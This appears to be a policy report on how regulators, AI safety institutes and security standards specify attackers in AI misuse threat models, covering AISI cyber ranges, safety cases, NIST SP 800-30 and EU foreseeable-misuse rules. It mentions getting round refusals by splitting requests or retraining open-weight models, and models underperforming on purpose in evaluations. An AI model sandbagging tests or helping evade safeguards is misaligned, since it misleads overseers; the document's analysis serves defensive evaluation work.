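The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other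 went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, so it may have combined the two sets. The requests don't mean that any company has broken the law.

Mondaq doesn't list risk modelling among the subjects, although the questions on safety may have covered it. Starting with evaluations and monitoring is understandable, because a regulator can check fairly easily whether a company has hired outside evaluators, while judging whether its scenarios are good enough requires knowledge of real attackers. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92 of the AI Act.

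By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.

The AI Office has set up a consortium to help it with cyberattacks, made up of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* says that Capgemini will model emerging cyber risks, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on request. With its own models of how attackers might use AI, the AI Office could check whether a company has tested the scenarios it chose, and also whether it has left out an important one.

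## How do the UK AI Security Institute and other government institutes specify threats?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests AI models but isn't a regulator, and it leaves release decisions to the models' developers. It keeps much of its threat modelling confidential, so outsiders have to piece together its approach from several publications.

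### What AISI publishes about attackers

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) limited the first misuse tests to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. In both areas, AISI wanted to know how far advanced AI lowers the barriers for "bad actors" who want to cause real-world harm. The term "bad actors" is even vaguer than "non-experts", the term used in Executive Order 14110.

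In a more specific early pilot study, AISI and the security company Trail of Bits considered a novice attempting a cyberattack. Trail of Bits divided the attack into tasks, such as finding a flaw and getting stolen data out, and compared language models with experts on each one. AISI concluded that the models of the time might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The study relied on experts' judgement and had no figures for how well people do without a model, so it didn't measure uplift.

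AISI also compared models with web search. The two mostly gave users the same level of information, but a model could sometimes coach a user through a problem. Models were often wrong, which could leave a novice worse off than before. A threat model that covers novices therefore has to consider whether they would notice the mistakes.

The AI Security Institute's research agenda describes a fuller method for cyber misuse. The institute works with government security experts to find scenarios that could cause significant harm. It then defines the capabilities a model would need in each scenario, and tries to establish how much expertise an attacker would need to get those capabilities out of the model. To study skilled attackers, it has a joint team of cyber and AI specialists push the model as far as they can. The team also looks for the minimum human help that an AI agent (a model that carries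 out multi-step tasks with tools) needs to finish a task. This minimum is useful in a threat model because it shows how much expert time a criminal group would still need.

The institute's early tests of criminal requests used only single questions. In a later study, *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) used scenarios that run over several exchanges with the model, which is closer to how a criminal would work. They worked with law enforcement and policy experts on three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft.

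Mai and colleagues found that current models gave minimal practical help with complex crime, though models with published weights gave substantially more after someone retrained them not to refuse. Splitting a request into innocent-looking questions also got more help than asking openly or using a jailbreak (a trick for getting round refusals). Both results support NIST's suggestion, made for chemical and biological threats, that developers assess how well an attacker can use AI models.

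### What AISI asks developers to specify

AISI's advice on safeguards asks the most of developers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. state what the safeguards must achieve;
2. describe the planned safeguards, including those that stop people getting harmful help from the model, those that keep attackers from using it at all, and those that keep the other two working over time;
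3. collect evidence that they work, partly from outsiders;
4. plan regular reassessments;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

A template turns the advice into a list of questions for the developer. The five steps don't cover security against theft of the model.

In the first step, which involves the threat model, AISI suggests turning a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. For example, a company that forbids malicious cyberattacks would require its safeguards to prevent users from carrying them out with the model. This requirement specifies the unacceptable outcome. AISI says only that it is "valuable" to also include the threat actors and any assumptions.

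That wording is too weak, because a requirement that doesn't specify an attacker is almost impossible to meet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested. A developer could meet a narrower requirement, such as stopping a person with no AI expertise who spends up to a week trying. The report also describes two models released six months apart. For some kinds of request, the later model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. If the first took 15 minutes, the second took ten hours. That would put off a curious teenager but probably not a determined terrorist, so the developer can't say whether the improvement is sufficient until it has decided which attacker the safeguards must stop.

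The Trends Report mostly describes people by skill. It sorts cyber tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year of experience and an expert at least ten. Models now complete apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These levels make progress easy to follow, but they don't cover an actor's motive, money or targets.

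For biology, the report includes a measurement of uplift. Non-experts who used advanced models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in ten people in the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three in the other group. Writing the protocol is also only one of the tasks an attacker would have to complete.

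### What AISI withholds

In 2024, AISI said it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to appear harmless. AISI also said it would publish only some results and restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Its research agenda names dual-use science as a priority but gives no details of that work, and the Trends Report leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

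The UK government argued from the start, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. There are good reasons for secrecy, especially in biology. But a developer without an agreement to receive sensitive information can learn much more from AISI about romance scams than about biological weapons. Outsiders also can't check whether AISI has chosen sensible attackers to model for the most dangerous threats.

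### From a claim of safety to a test score

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation already write them. In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) adapted the method to cyber risk in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template is for an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even with no safeguards.

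The developer starts with a broad claim and keeps dividing it into narrower ones until test results can support them. A risk model in the template consists of a threat actor, a "harm vector" (the method of attack) and a target. The table shows one branch from top to bottom.

| Level | Claim | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The template doesn't define "unacceptable"; someone else has to decide |
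| Type of attack | Conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk | New kinds of attack need a separate argument, based on monitoring after release |
| Risk model | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The developer may not know of an easier attack, perhaps because governments keep it secret |
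| Proxy tasks | The model stays below the apprentice level on two sets of hacking challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | The challenges may not resemble real infrastructure, or the developer may have picked ones its model does badly on |
| Test set-up | An automated test with human oversight, along with any other set-ups the developer chose, covers the ways this attacker could use the model | The developer may have left out an important set-up, such as beginners working with a chatbot |
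| Result | The model scored below the threshold, and the testers got the best out of it | The testers may have used weak prompts or tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose |

Suppose apprentices with only the internet solve 40% of the flaw-finding challenges and non-experts solve 10%. The model, tested with some human oversight, solves 25%. This is below the apprentices' score, so the claim holds for this set of challenges. A year later, someone publishes better tools for running the model, and its score rises to 45%. The claim about the risk model then loses its support, and so does every claim that depends on it. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds for this reason. If the threshold had been 20%, the model would have exceeded it in the first test.

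The example also shows that a model can more than double what a non-expert achieves and still pass, because the template only counts uplift that moves the attacker to a higher tier. The template doesn't yet cover attackers who use a model to carry out more attacks at the same skill level, as the phishing group did. Goemans and colleagues list this as a subject for further research.

Developers should test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. This assumes that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, which is plausible if attacks can be ranked by difficulty. But as the hospital ransomware gang showed, an AI model too unreliable to guide a beginner might still save an expert a lot of time, so developers should add a risk model for an expert who is short of time.

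New kinds of attack are even harder to deal with, because developers can't write tests for attacks that no one has thought of. For these, the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might spread faster than the developer can react, and that companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

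The template also treats each claim as either true or false. If an argument depends on six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future versions. Even rough probabilities would be a big improvement, because they would show which claim most needs better evidence.

Inability arguments about cyberattacks are now much harder to make for the most capable models. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, so Anthropic could hardly claim that the model performed below the level of an apprentice. The developer of such a model must instead argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. AISI has also published an example of that argument, in which the developer keeps testing its safeguards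 after release, for instance by paying people who break them, and improves them if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

### Which attacker does the 32-step test represent?

Hacking challenges test skills separately, but a real attacker has to combine them. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the needs of risk modelling inspired the move from public hacking challenges to custom ranges.

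One cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. It has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model being tested gets standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes.

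The test best fits an attacker who can set up an AI agent and pay for a long run, already has access to the victim's network, and doesn't mind setting off alarms. The hospital ransomware gang matches this reasonably well. Once the gang has bought a stolen password, the test covers roughly the task that takes its expert two weeks, though on a small network. The test doesn't cover choosing a victim, getting the password, negotiating the ransom or hiding the money.

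Even the final harm is a little unclear. AISI describes the attack as ending in full takeover of the network, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected database. The difference matters because a spy would need only the data, while a ransomware gang needs enough control to lock the systems.

In the April results, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But even a 30% success rate is high for a criminal who doesn't care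 which company he robs. He would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once against five networks like this one, if the attempts were independent.

A threat profile should also specify how much the attacker can spend on each attempt, because *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept rising as models used more computing power, with no plateau.

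The most important omission is the defenders. Nobody on the simulated network watches for intruders, the network has no defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team that would then stop the attack. A model that could otherwise complete every step would finish the attack only 19% of the time (0.95<sup>32</sup>). If the chance were 1% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Success therefore depends heavily on the chance of detection at each step, which the test doesn't measure. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

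In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests now probably need active defenders. They explain that such tests are rare because they cost much more to build and because the results depend on how good the defenders are. A developer would have to specify the defenders about as carefully as the attacker.

AISI has partly addressed this with a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. The model starts without a password for the company's systems and has to gain administrative control of the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's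 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had done best in an earlier comparison on The Last Ones. Success on a weakly defended network is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do against a better defended one.

Zero Energy includes automatic protection on individual machines, but still no security team or other response to an intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results apply to an attacker who has bypassed them or has an equally capable model without safeguards. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which removed part of the pathway the test was meant to add. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so even this range can't show how much uplift the hospital gang's expert would get.

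The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity authority, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It still advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Developers should do the same with their cyber threat models.

### The international network, China and Japan

Other government institutes have published less about particular attackers. In a joint statement in November 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that includes the UK and US institutes, agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. An assessment could have most of these qualities and still be about the wrong attackers. The practical work is a little more specific, though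 its subjects are still categories of risk. According to AISI, a joint testing exercise on AI agents in July 2025 covered subjects including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee first published in September 2024, is also mainly a catalogue of risks. It separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. The entry on dual-use technology is more specific and closely resembles the definition in Executive Order 14110. It warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. As in the order, the actor is very broad and the tasks aren't connected in a pathway. The second version, from September 2025, adds a scheme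 for grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, none of which describes an attacker.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published two guides in September 2024. The evaluation guide mostly names categories, listing ten perspectives such as harmful output, disinformation, privacy and security. The red-teaming guide comes closest to covering actors and pathways, because testers take the attacker's point of view and write risk scenarios and then attack scenarios for a particular system. But it is mainly about attacks on AI systems, so a developer using its procedure for a misuse threat model would have to extend each scenario beyond the model's answer to include what the attacker does with it and who gets hurt.

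## Can cybersecurity risk assessment standards serve as a template?

Cybersecurity specialists were describing attackers and their methods long before AI developers had to, so developers have existing work to build on. In its draft AI 800-1, NIST suggests using the document alongside older guidance, including NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30. A task force from NIST, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies wrote this guide for US federal agencies, and other organisations can use it voluntarily. Developers can borrow a good deal from it, but they have to be careful, because it is mainly for organisations protecting their own computers and the work that depends on them.

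### How SP 800-30 assesses an attack

In NIST's SP 800-30, a threat source starts a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes harm. Threat sources include adversaries, human error, equipment failure and natural disasters. The assessor describes adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting.

A threat event may be a single action by the adversary, such as intercepting data on a hotel's network. That example comes from *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. The outline calls NIST's sample list of hostile events "giant" and says it needs radical thinning, so a developer shouldn't expect to use the list unchanged.

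A threat scenario is a sequence of events. NIST considers it more useful to analyse how an attacker could exploit several vulnerabilities together than to analyse each one separately, because an attacker can reach some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others. A vulnerability can also lie outside the software, for example in a poorly designed procedure or a dependence on one supplier. The assessor also looks for predisposing conditions, which make harm more or less likely once an attack has begun. For instance, a computer with no outside connection is less exposed to attacks over a network.

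The assessor then estimates, for a stated period such as a year, how likely an adversary is to start the attack and how likely the attack is to do harm once it has started. The assessor combines these into an overall likelihood, and combines that with the impact to get the risk.

NIST doesn't prescribe a formula for assessing risk. An organisation chooses its own scale and can use numbers, words or a mixture. But NIST asks for a reason for each value, so that other experts can reproduce the result and the organisation can compare it with later assessments.

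### The ransomware gang from the hospital's side

The hospital ransomware gang from the earlier threat profile can illustrate this. An AI developer assessed the gang in that profile, but SP 800-30 is a more natural fit for a hospital that the gang might attack.

Suppose the country has 250 regional hospitals, and the gang's only network expert spends two weeks on each attempt. She can attack about 25 hospitals a year, so each hospital has a 10% chance of being a target. If an AI model halves the time she needs, the gang can attack 50 hospitals a year, and the chance rises to 20%. All the figures in the table are invented, and the hospital has decided to multiply the likelihoods.

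| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One expert, two weeks per attempt | One expert, one week per attempt |
| Intent | Ransom | Same |
| Targeting | Any regional hospital | Same |
| Threat events | The gang buys a password, explores the network, deletes the backups and locks the systems | Same, but faster |
| Vulnerabilities | Staff log in with only a password; the backups are on the main network | Same |
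| Predisposing condition | Old scanners that run only on outdated software | Same |
| Likelihood that the gang attacks this hospital within a year | 10% | 20% |
| Likelihood that an attack does harm | 30% | 40%, because the hospital has less time to notice |
| Overall likelihood | 3% | 8% |
| Impact | $20 million, and cancelled operations | Same |
| Expected loss per year | $0.6 million | $1.6 million |

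The model has raised the hospital's risk by a factor of about 2.7, although it has given the gang no new kind of attack. The hospital would miss this increase if it used a crude verbal scale on which "low" meant anything below 10%, because both overall likelihoods would be low.

NIST allows an organisation to assess different types of harm separately, which is sensible here because money and patients' health are hard to add together. The hospital could report an expected loss of $1.6 million alongside an 8% chance of having to cancel operations.

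The table also helps the hospital choose a defence. Moving the backups off the main network might cut the likelihood of harm from 40% to 10%. The overall likelihood would then be 2%, lower than before the gang had the model. NIST adds that redesigning the work is sometimes the most effective protection. For example, the hospital could practise running its wards on paper for a few days.

A measure that helps one hospital may not help the others, though. Adversaries can respond to defences by picking a less protected target, which is one form of what NIST calls "threat shifting". If the gang skips this hospital and attacks another, it still makes 50 attempts a year. At a 40% success rate, it harms 20 hospitals, compared with 7.5 before it had the model. The hospital can reasonably report that its own risk has fallen, but the AI developer can't report a lower risk from its model, which still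 helps the gang harm about 20 hospitals a year.

### What ISO/IEC 27005, the kill chain, ATT&CK and STRIDE add

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on managing information security risks, describes two ways to identify those risks. In the asset-based approach, the organisation lists its assets and looks for threats and vulnerabilities for each one. In the event-based approach, it starts with who might want to cause harm and what they might try to achieve, then works out how they could do it. A developer writing a misuse threat model should use the event-based approach, since the people and things at risk, such as patients and hospital records, won't appear in a list of the developer's own assets.

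The defence company Lockheed Martin published the cyber kill chain in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, preparing a weapon, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing malicious software, controlling it remotely, and acting on the attacker's goal. Defenders can stop the attack at any stage, which is the same idea as the "pathway defeat" that the DHS weapons office wanted for biological attacks. But the seven stages don't fit every attack. The ransomware gang skips most of the early stages by buying a password and logging in, and the chain ends before the gang has to launder the money.

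ATT&CK, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that real attackers have used and sorts them by aim. The gang's use of a bought password is "Valid Accounts", deleting the backups is "Inhibit System Recovery", and locking the files is "Data Encrypted for Impact". If a developer uses these names in its threat profile, a hospital or a police investigator will know which techniques the developer means. But the catalogue doesn't give the likelihood of an attack, and it may be missing techniques that nobody has observed yet.

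STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised, is a checklist of six things that can go wrong in each part of a system: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, denying an action afterwards, disclosing information, denying service, and gaining privileges. It is the least useful of the four for misuse. A developer could use it to find ways for a criminal to take over a vetted customer's account. But if a paying customer asks for a polite email, gets one, and uses it for fraud, none of the six has happened to the developer's system.

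### What AI developers can borrow

Rating adversaries on capability, intent and targeting is useful because many AI threat models describe only skill. The AI Security Institute's four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, correspond roughly to capability. Adding intent and targeting would distinguish a ransomware gang from an equally skilled state hacker who wants to stay hidden in one ministry. The gang can try another target after a failure, while the state hacker may get only one chance.

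Attack chains also work for threats that don't involve computers, and NIST already uses them for the threat profiles in AI 800-1. SP 800-30 notes that a scenario "tells a story", which makes it useful for explaining a risk as well as analysing it. That matters for AI companies, where the executives who approve a release may know little about hacking or biology.

The two likelihoods are also worth rating separately, because a model can bring in more attackers (accessibility) without helping each one succeed (attainment), or the reverse. A single rating of "likelihood: moderate" does not show which of these the developer expects, and they call for different safeguards. Identity checks may discourage people from starting, while filtering dangerous technical answers mainly makes attackers less likely to succeed.

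Threat shifting may be the most useful idea in SP 800-30 for choosing safeguards. NIST lists four ways adversaries can shift, and each has an equivalent in AI misuse. The examples are invented.

| What the adversary changes | The gang's response to a new safeguard on the model |
|---|---|
| Time | Waits for a competitor to release a similar model |
| Target | Attacks smaller hospitals, where it needs less help |
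| Resources | Pays for more accounts, or hires someone who can get round refusals |
| Method | Splits its request into innocent-looking questions, or downloads an open model |

A developer that claims a safeguard has removed a risk should go through this list first. NIST warns that adversaries' responses are not always predictable, and that sophisticated adversaries tend to take the path of least resistance. A gang may find it easier to download another model that is good enough than to defeat the safeguard.

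A shared vocabulary would help too, though fewer established terms exist outside cybersecurity. ATT&CK's names are useful because defenders have agreed on them and linked them to real cases. No comparable public catalogue seems to exist for biological attacks, and a detailed one might help attackers. Developers could still agree on names for broad stages, such as design, acquisition, production and release, without describing the techniques.

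### Where the comparison breaks down

Organisations mostly use SP 800-30 to protect themselves, whereas an AI developer has to assess harm to strangers. If the gang's attack costs a hospital $20 million, the developer may only lose a few subscriptions and get some bad publicity. NIST lets organisations decide in advance that events below a certain impact need no further analysis, so a developer that counted only its own losses could exclude attacks on hospitals at the first step.

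SP 800-30 offers a partial answer. It includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, and it mentions threats that reach other organisations through the one doing the assessment. A developer could therefore list harm to the hospitals in its impact column. This works for ransomware, because the harm passes through the hospital's computers, but not for a biological weapon. NIST defines a threat as something that acts through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access or by destroying data. Someone who pays for a chatbot, follows its advice and releases a pathogen may never break into a computer or damage any data, in which case the resulting deaths would not count as an impact under NIST's definition.

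NIST recognises in its newer work that misuse needs separate treatment. AI 800-1 covers harm to public safety and national security rather than harm to the developer. MeriTalk reports that NIST is also considering a two-part update to its incident response guidance. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. In the report behind this plan, NIST warns that the usual response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

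NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) also focuses on the organisation itself. It introduces a draft on how to report technology risks, including AI, to executives. The draft describes these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other business risks. This is a good way to divide a company's budget, but it doesn't give a developer a figure for the harm its model causes the public.

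The idea of a vulnerability is also hard to apply when the model is the attacker's tool. In the hospital case, the vulnerabilities are the weak logins and badly placed backups, which the hospital can fix but the model's developer can't. The developer can fix weaknesses in its own safeguards, which NIST says are often brittle. But the gang benefits mainly from the model's knowledge of networks, which is also why honest network administrators pay for the model. Unlike an ordinary security fix, removing that knowledge would make the model worse for everyone.

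One model release can also help many attackers. Suppose each of 1,000 people who want to cause a disaster has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year with the model's help. Someone assessing any one of them would call the risk negligible. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. But the chances may well be correlated, because a single published trick for getting around the model's refusals could help all of them at the same time.

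In SP 800-30, NIST generally treats the worst single impact among separate risks as an upper limit on their combined impact, but warns that this limit may fail when several risks materialise at once. With AI misuse, this exception could easily become the norm. If a ransomware gang locks one hospital's systems, the hospital can send its ambulances to a neighbour, but if the gang has locked the neighbour's systems too, patients are in much more danger than two separate assessments would suggest.

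For biological weapons, the missing incident record is probably the worst problem. NIST's method doesn't strictly need a record, since it bases the likelihood of a hostile attack on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, and mentions historical evidence mainly for accidents and failures. But people who assess ransomware can check their judgement against thousands of real attacks, while people who assess a kind of biological attack that hasn't happened in 50 years have very little to check theirs against. By a standard calculation, 50 years without an attack is compatible with any yearly probability from almost zero up to about 6%, assuming the probability stayed the same throughout. Even a probability well below 6% would be alarming for an attack that could kill a million people. The record also predates AI that could help an attacker.

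Some kinds of AI misuse are harder to test realistically than cyberattacks. A hospital can hire professionals to break into its network and see how far they get. NIST notes that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical in other fields, and gives the example of making a volatile substance. It also warns that governments and others may closely guard information about some risks, including chemical and biological ones.

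For cyber misuse, a developer can use most of the method in SP 800-30, as long as it counts harm to all potential victims and replaces the probability of one attack with the number of attacks per year. NIST already suggests considering frequency when an attack is almost certain to happen within the period being assessed. For biological misuse, the developer should keep the ratings of adversaries and the attack chain, but treat any final score as a rough way to rank scenarios, because multiplying two guessed likelihoods by a guessed death toll gives a number that looks more precise than it is.

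### Standards for securing AI, and for attackers who use it

Several newer frameworks apply cybersecurity methods to AI, but most treat the AI system as the target. MITRE's ATLAS is a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting training data or stealing a model. The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, covering areas such as supply chains, testing and updates. NIST's draft taxonomy (2026) focuses on attacks on AI agents.

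If a misuse threat model includes theft of the weights or ways to bypass refusals, the developer can take the names of these attacks from ATLAS. The developer would still have to describe what the attacker does afterwards and who gets hurt.

NIST considers both sides in its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, came out in December 2025. It goes through the framework's 106 desired outcomes, such as understanding the organisation's legal duties, and gives each a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in three areas:

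- Secure is about protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
- Defend is about using AI to improve cybersecurity, for example by sorting through alerts.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI.

Thwart is the area closest to misuse. Megas and colleagues expect AI to help attackers at every stage, from finding flaws to stealing data, and to give unsophisticated attackers new abilities. They single out the speed and scale of such attacks, the ease of launching them, and AI's ability to adapt. Their examples include personalised phishing with faked audio or video, malware that avoids detection, and AI agents that carry out several phases of an attack by themselves.

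All this would help the hospital, which would learn, for instance, that it may have less time to react and that its staff need new training on phishing. But the advice in Thwart is for the organisation under attack, not for the company whose model the attacker is using. The profile is also meant for organisations that develop AI. They could use Thwart to protect themselves, but it doesn't tell them how to work out whom their own models might help. The profile covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't address biological weapons.

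Thwart also looked less finished than the other areas, at least at the start of the draft's governance table. For seven of the first eight outcomes, its advice was that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The exception was the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept, which got the highest priority because attacks using AI may require new recommendations. These eight outcomes may not be typical, since governance can reasonably be expected to change less than, say, the detection of intruders. But a hospital that had set its limit at a 5% yearly chance of a serious attack would need advice on governance, since the gang's model raised its risk from 3% to 8%.

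NIST accepted comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions on it in April and May. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, uses the profile's new name and still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. NIST doesn't appear to have published a later draft.

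## Do ISO/IEC and European harmonised standards cover intentional misuse?

Cybersecurity standards such as SP 800-30 start from an attacker, whereas product-safety standards, which influenced the EU AI Act more, start from an ordinary user who makes a mistake or takes a shortcut. Their term for this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act uses the same term, and readers disagree about whether it includes crime.

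Suppose a company sells banks a customer service chatbot that answers questions about accounts and can email a copy of the conversation to any address the user types in. A fraudster gets it to write that an account is locked and that the owner must call a certain number, then has the conversation emailed to a stranger. The email comes from the bank, so it passes the spam filter. The stranger calls the number and gives away her password.

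### A term from product safety

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, advises people who write standards. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and gives the elderly, children and people with disabilities as examples of users. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) quotes nearly the same definition from the 1999 edition of the guide. The term also appears in EU machinery law, according to *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* by KAN, a German workplace safety body.

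Under Guide 51, a supplier identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then looks for hazards. The supplier estimates the risk from each hazard and reduces that risk until it is tolerable. The supplier should change the design first, add protective devices second, and rely on warnings last. ISO/IEC explains that even well-designed guards can fail and that people may ignore instructions.

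This order suits the chatbot well. The best fix is to send conversations only to the address the bank already has for that customer. A filter that blocks suspicious messages would be a guard, which the fraudster could try to get round, and a warning on the bank's website might never reach the stranger. Product safety therefore offers useful advice about criminals, if the supplier has to consider them.

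### What Article 9 asks

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

The term matters most in Article 9, which requires a risk management system for high-risk AI systems. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that high-risk uses include recruitment, education and creditworthiness assessment. An ordinary customer-service chatbot probably isn't high-risk, but Article 9 would apply if it also assessed loan applicants' creditworthiness. The seller would then have to assess the risk of the fraudster's trick under this article, although the trick works equally well on both kinds of chatbot. The rest of the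 example assumes that the chatbot does assess loan applicants.

Article 9 treats misuse unevenly, as the table shows. It is based on the European Commission's *Article 9* and the European Commission's *Recital 65*. (A recital explains the law but doesn't create duties by itself.)

| Passage | What the provider does | Does it cover foreseeable misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(2)(a) | Identify and analyse risks | Mentions only the intended purpose |
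| Article 9(2)(b) | Estimate and evaluate risks | Yes |
| Article 9(2)(d) | Adopt measures | Refers only to risks identified under (a) |
| Article 9(5)(a) | Reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible | Apparently, since it refers to all of paragraph 2 |
| Recital 65 | Identify risks and implement measures | Yes |

On a literal reading of 9(2), the seller could estimate the risk of fraud and then do nothing about it. That would make the estimate pointless and conflict with the recital, so the better reading is that the seller must also reduce the risk.

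However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The recital says providers shouldn't have to give a system extra training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider it. The seller would therefore have to restrict the email function, which is easy, but might not have to train the chatbot to recognise scams.

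Article 9 also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The stranger has lost money, so the seller might argue that the fraud falls outside it. The argument is weak, because EU law treats property and personal data as fundamental rights, but a threat model wouldn't need to invoke those rights to count stolen savings as harm.

### Is a criminal's behaviour "reasonably foreseeable"?

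The best support for excluding criminal use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes from a working group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which tried to reconcile how different industries used such terms. Its document, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), limits reasonably foreseeable misuse to "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". It calls knowingly unlawful use "abuse", and advises that manufacturers and standards writers need not consider abuse except in some areas, such as security.

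According to the Johner Institute's *Foreseeable misuse, abnormal use*, medical-device standards separate foreseeable misuse from "abnormal use", which includes sabotage. One of the institute's examples of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms so that nobody sets them off by accident. He means no harm, so abnormal use isn't limited to crime, and the category excludes some deliberate behaviour from foreseeable misuse.

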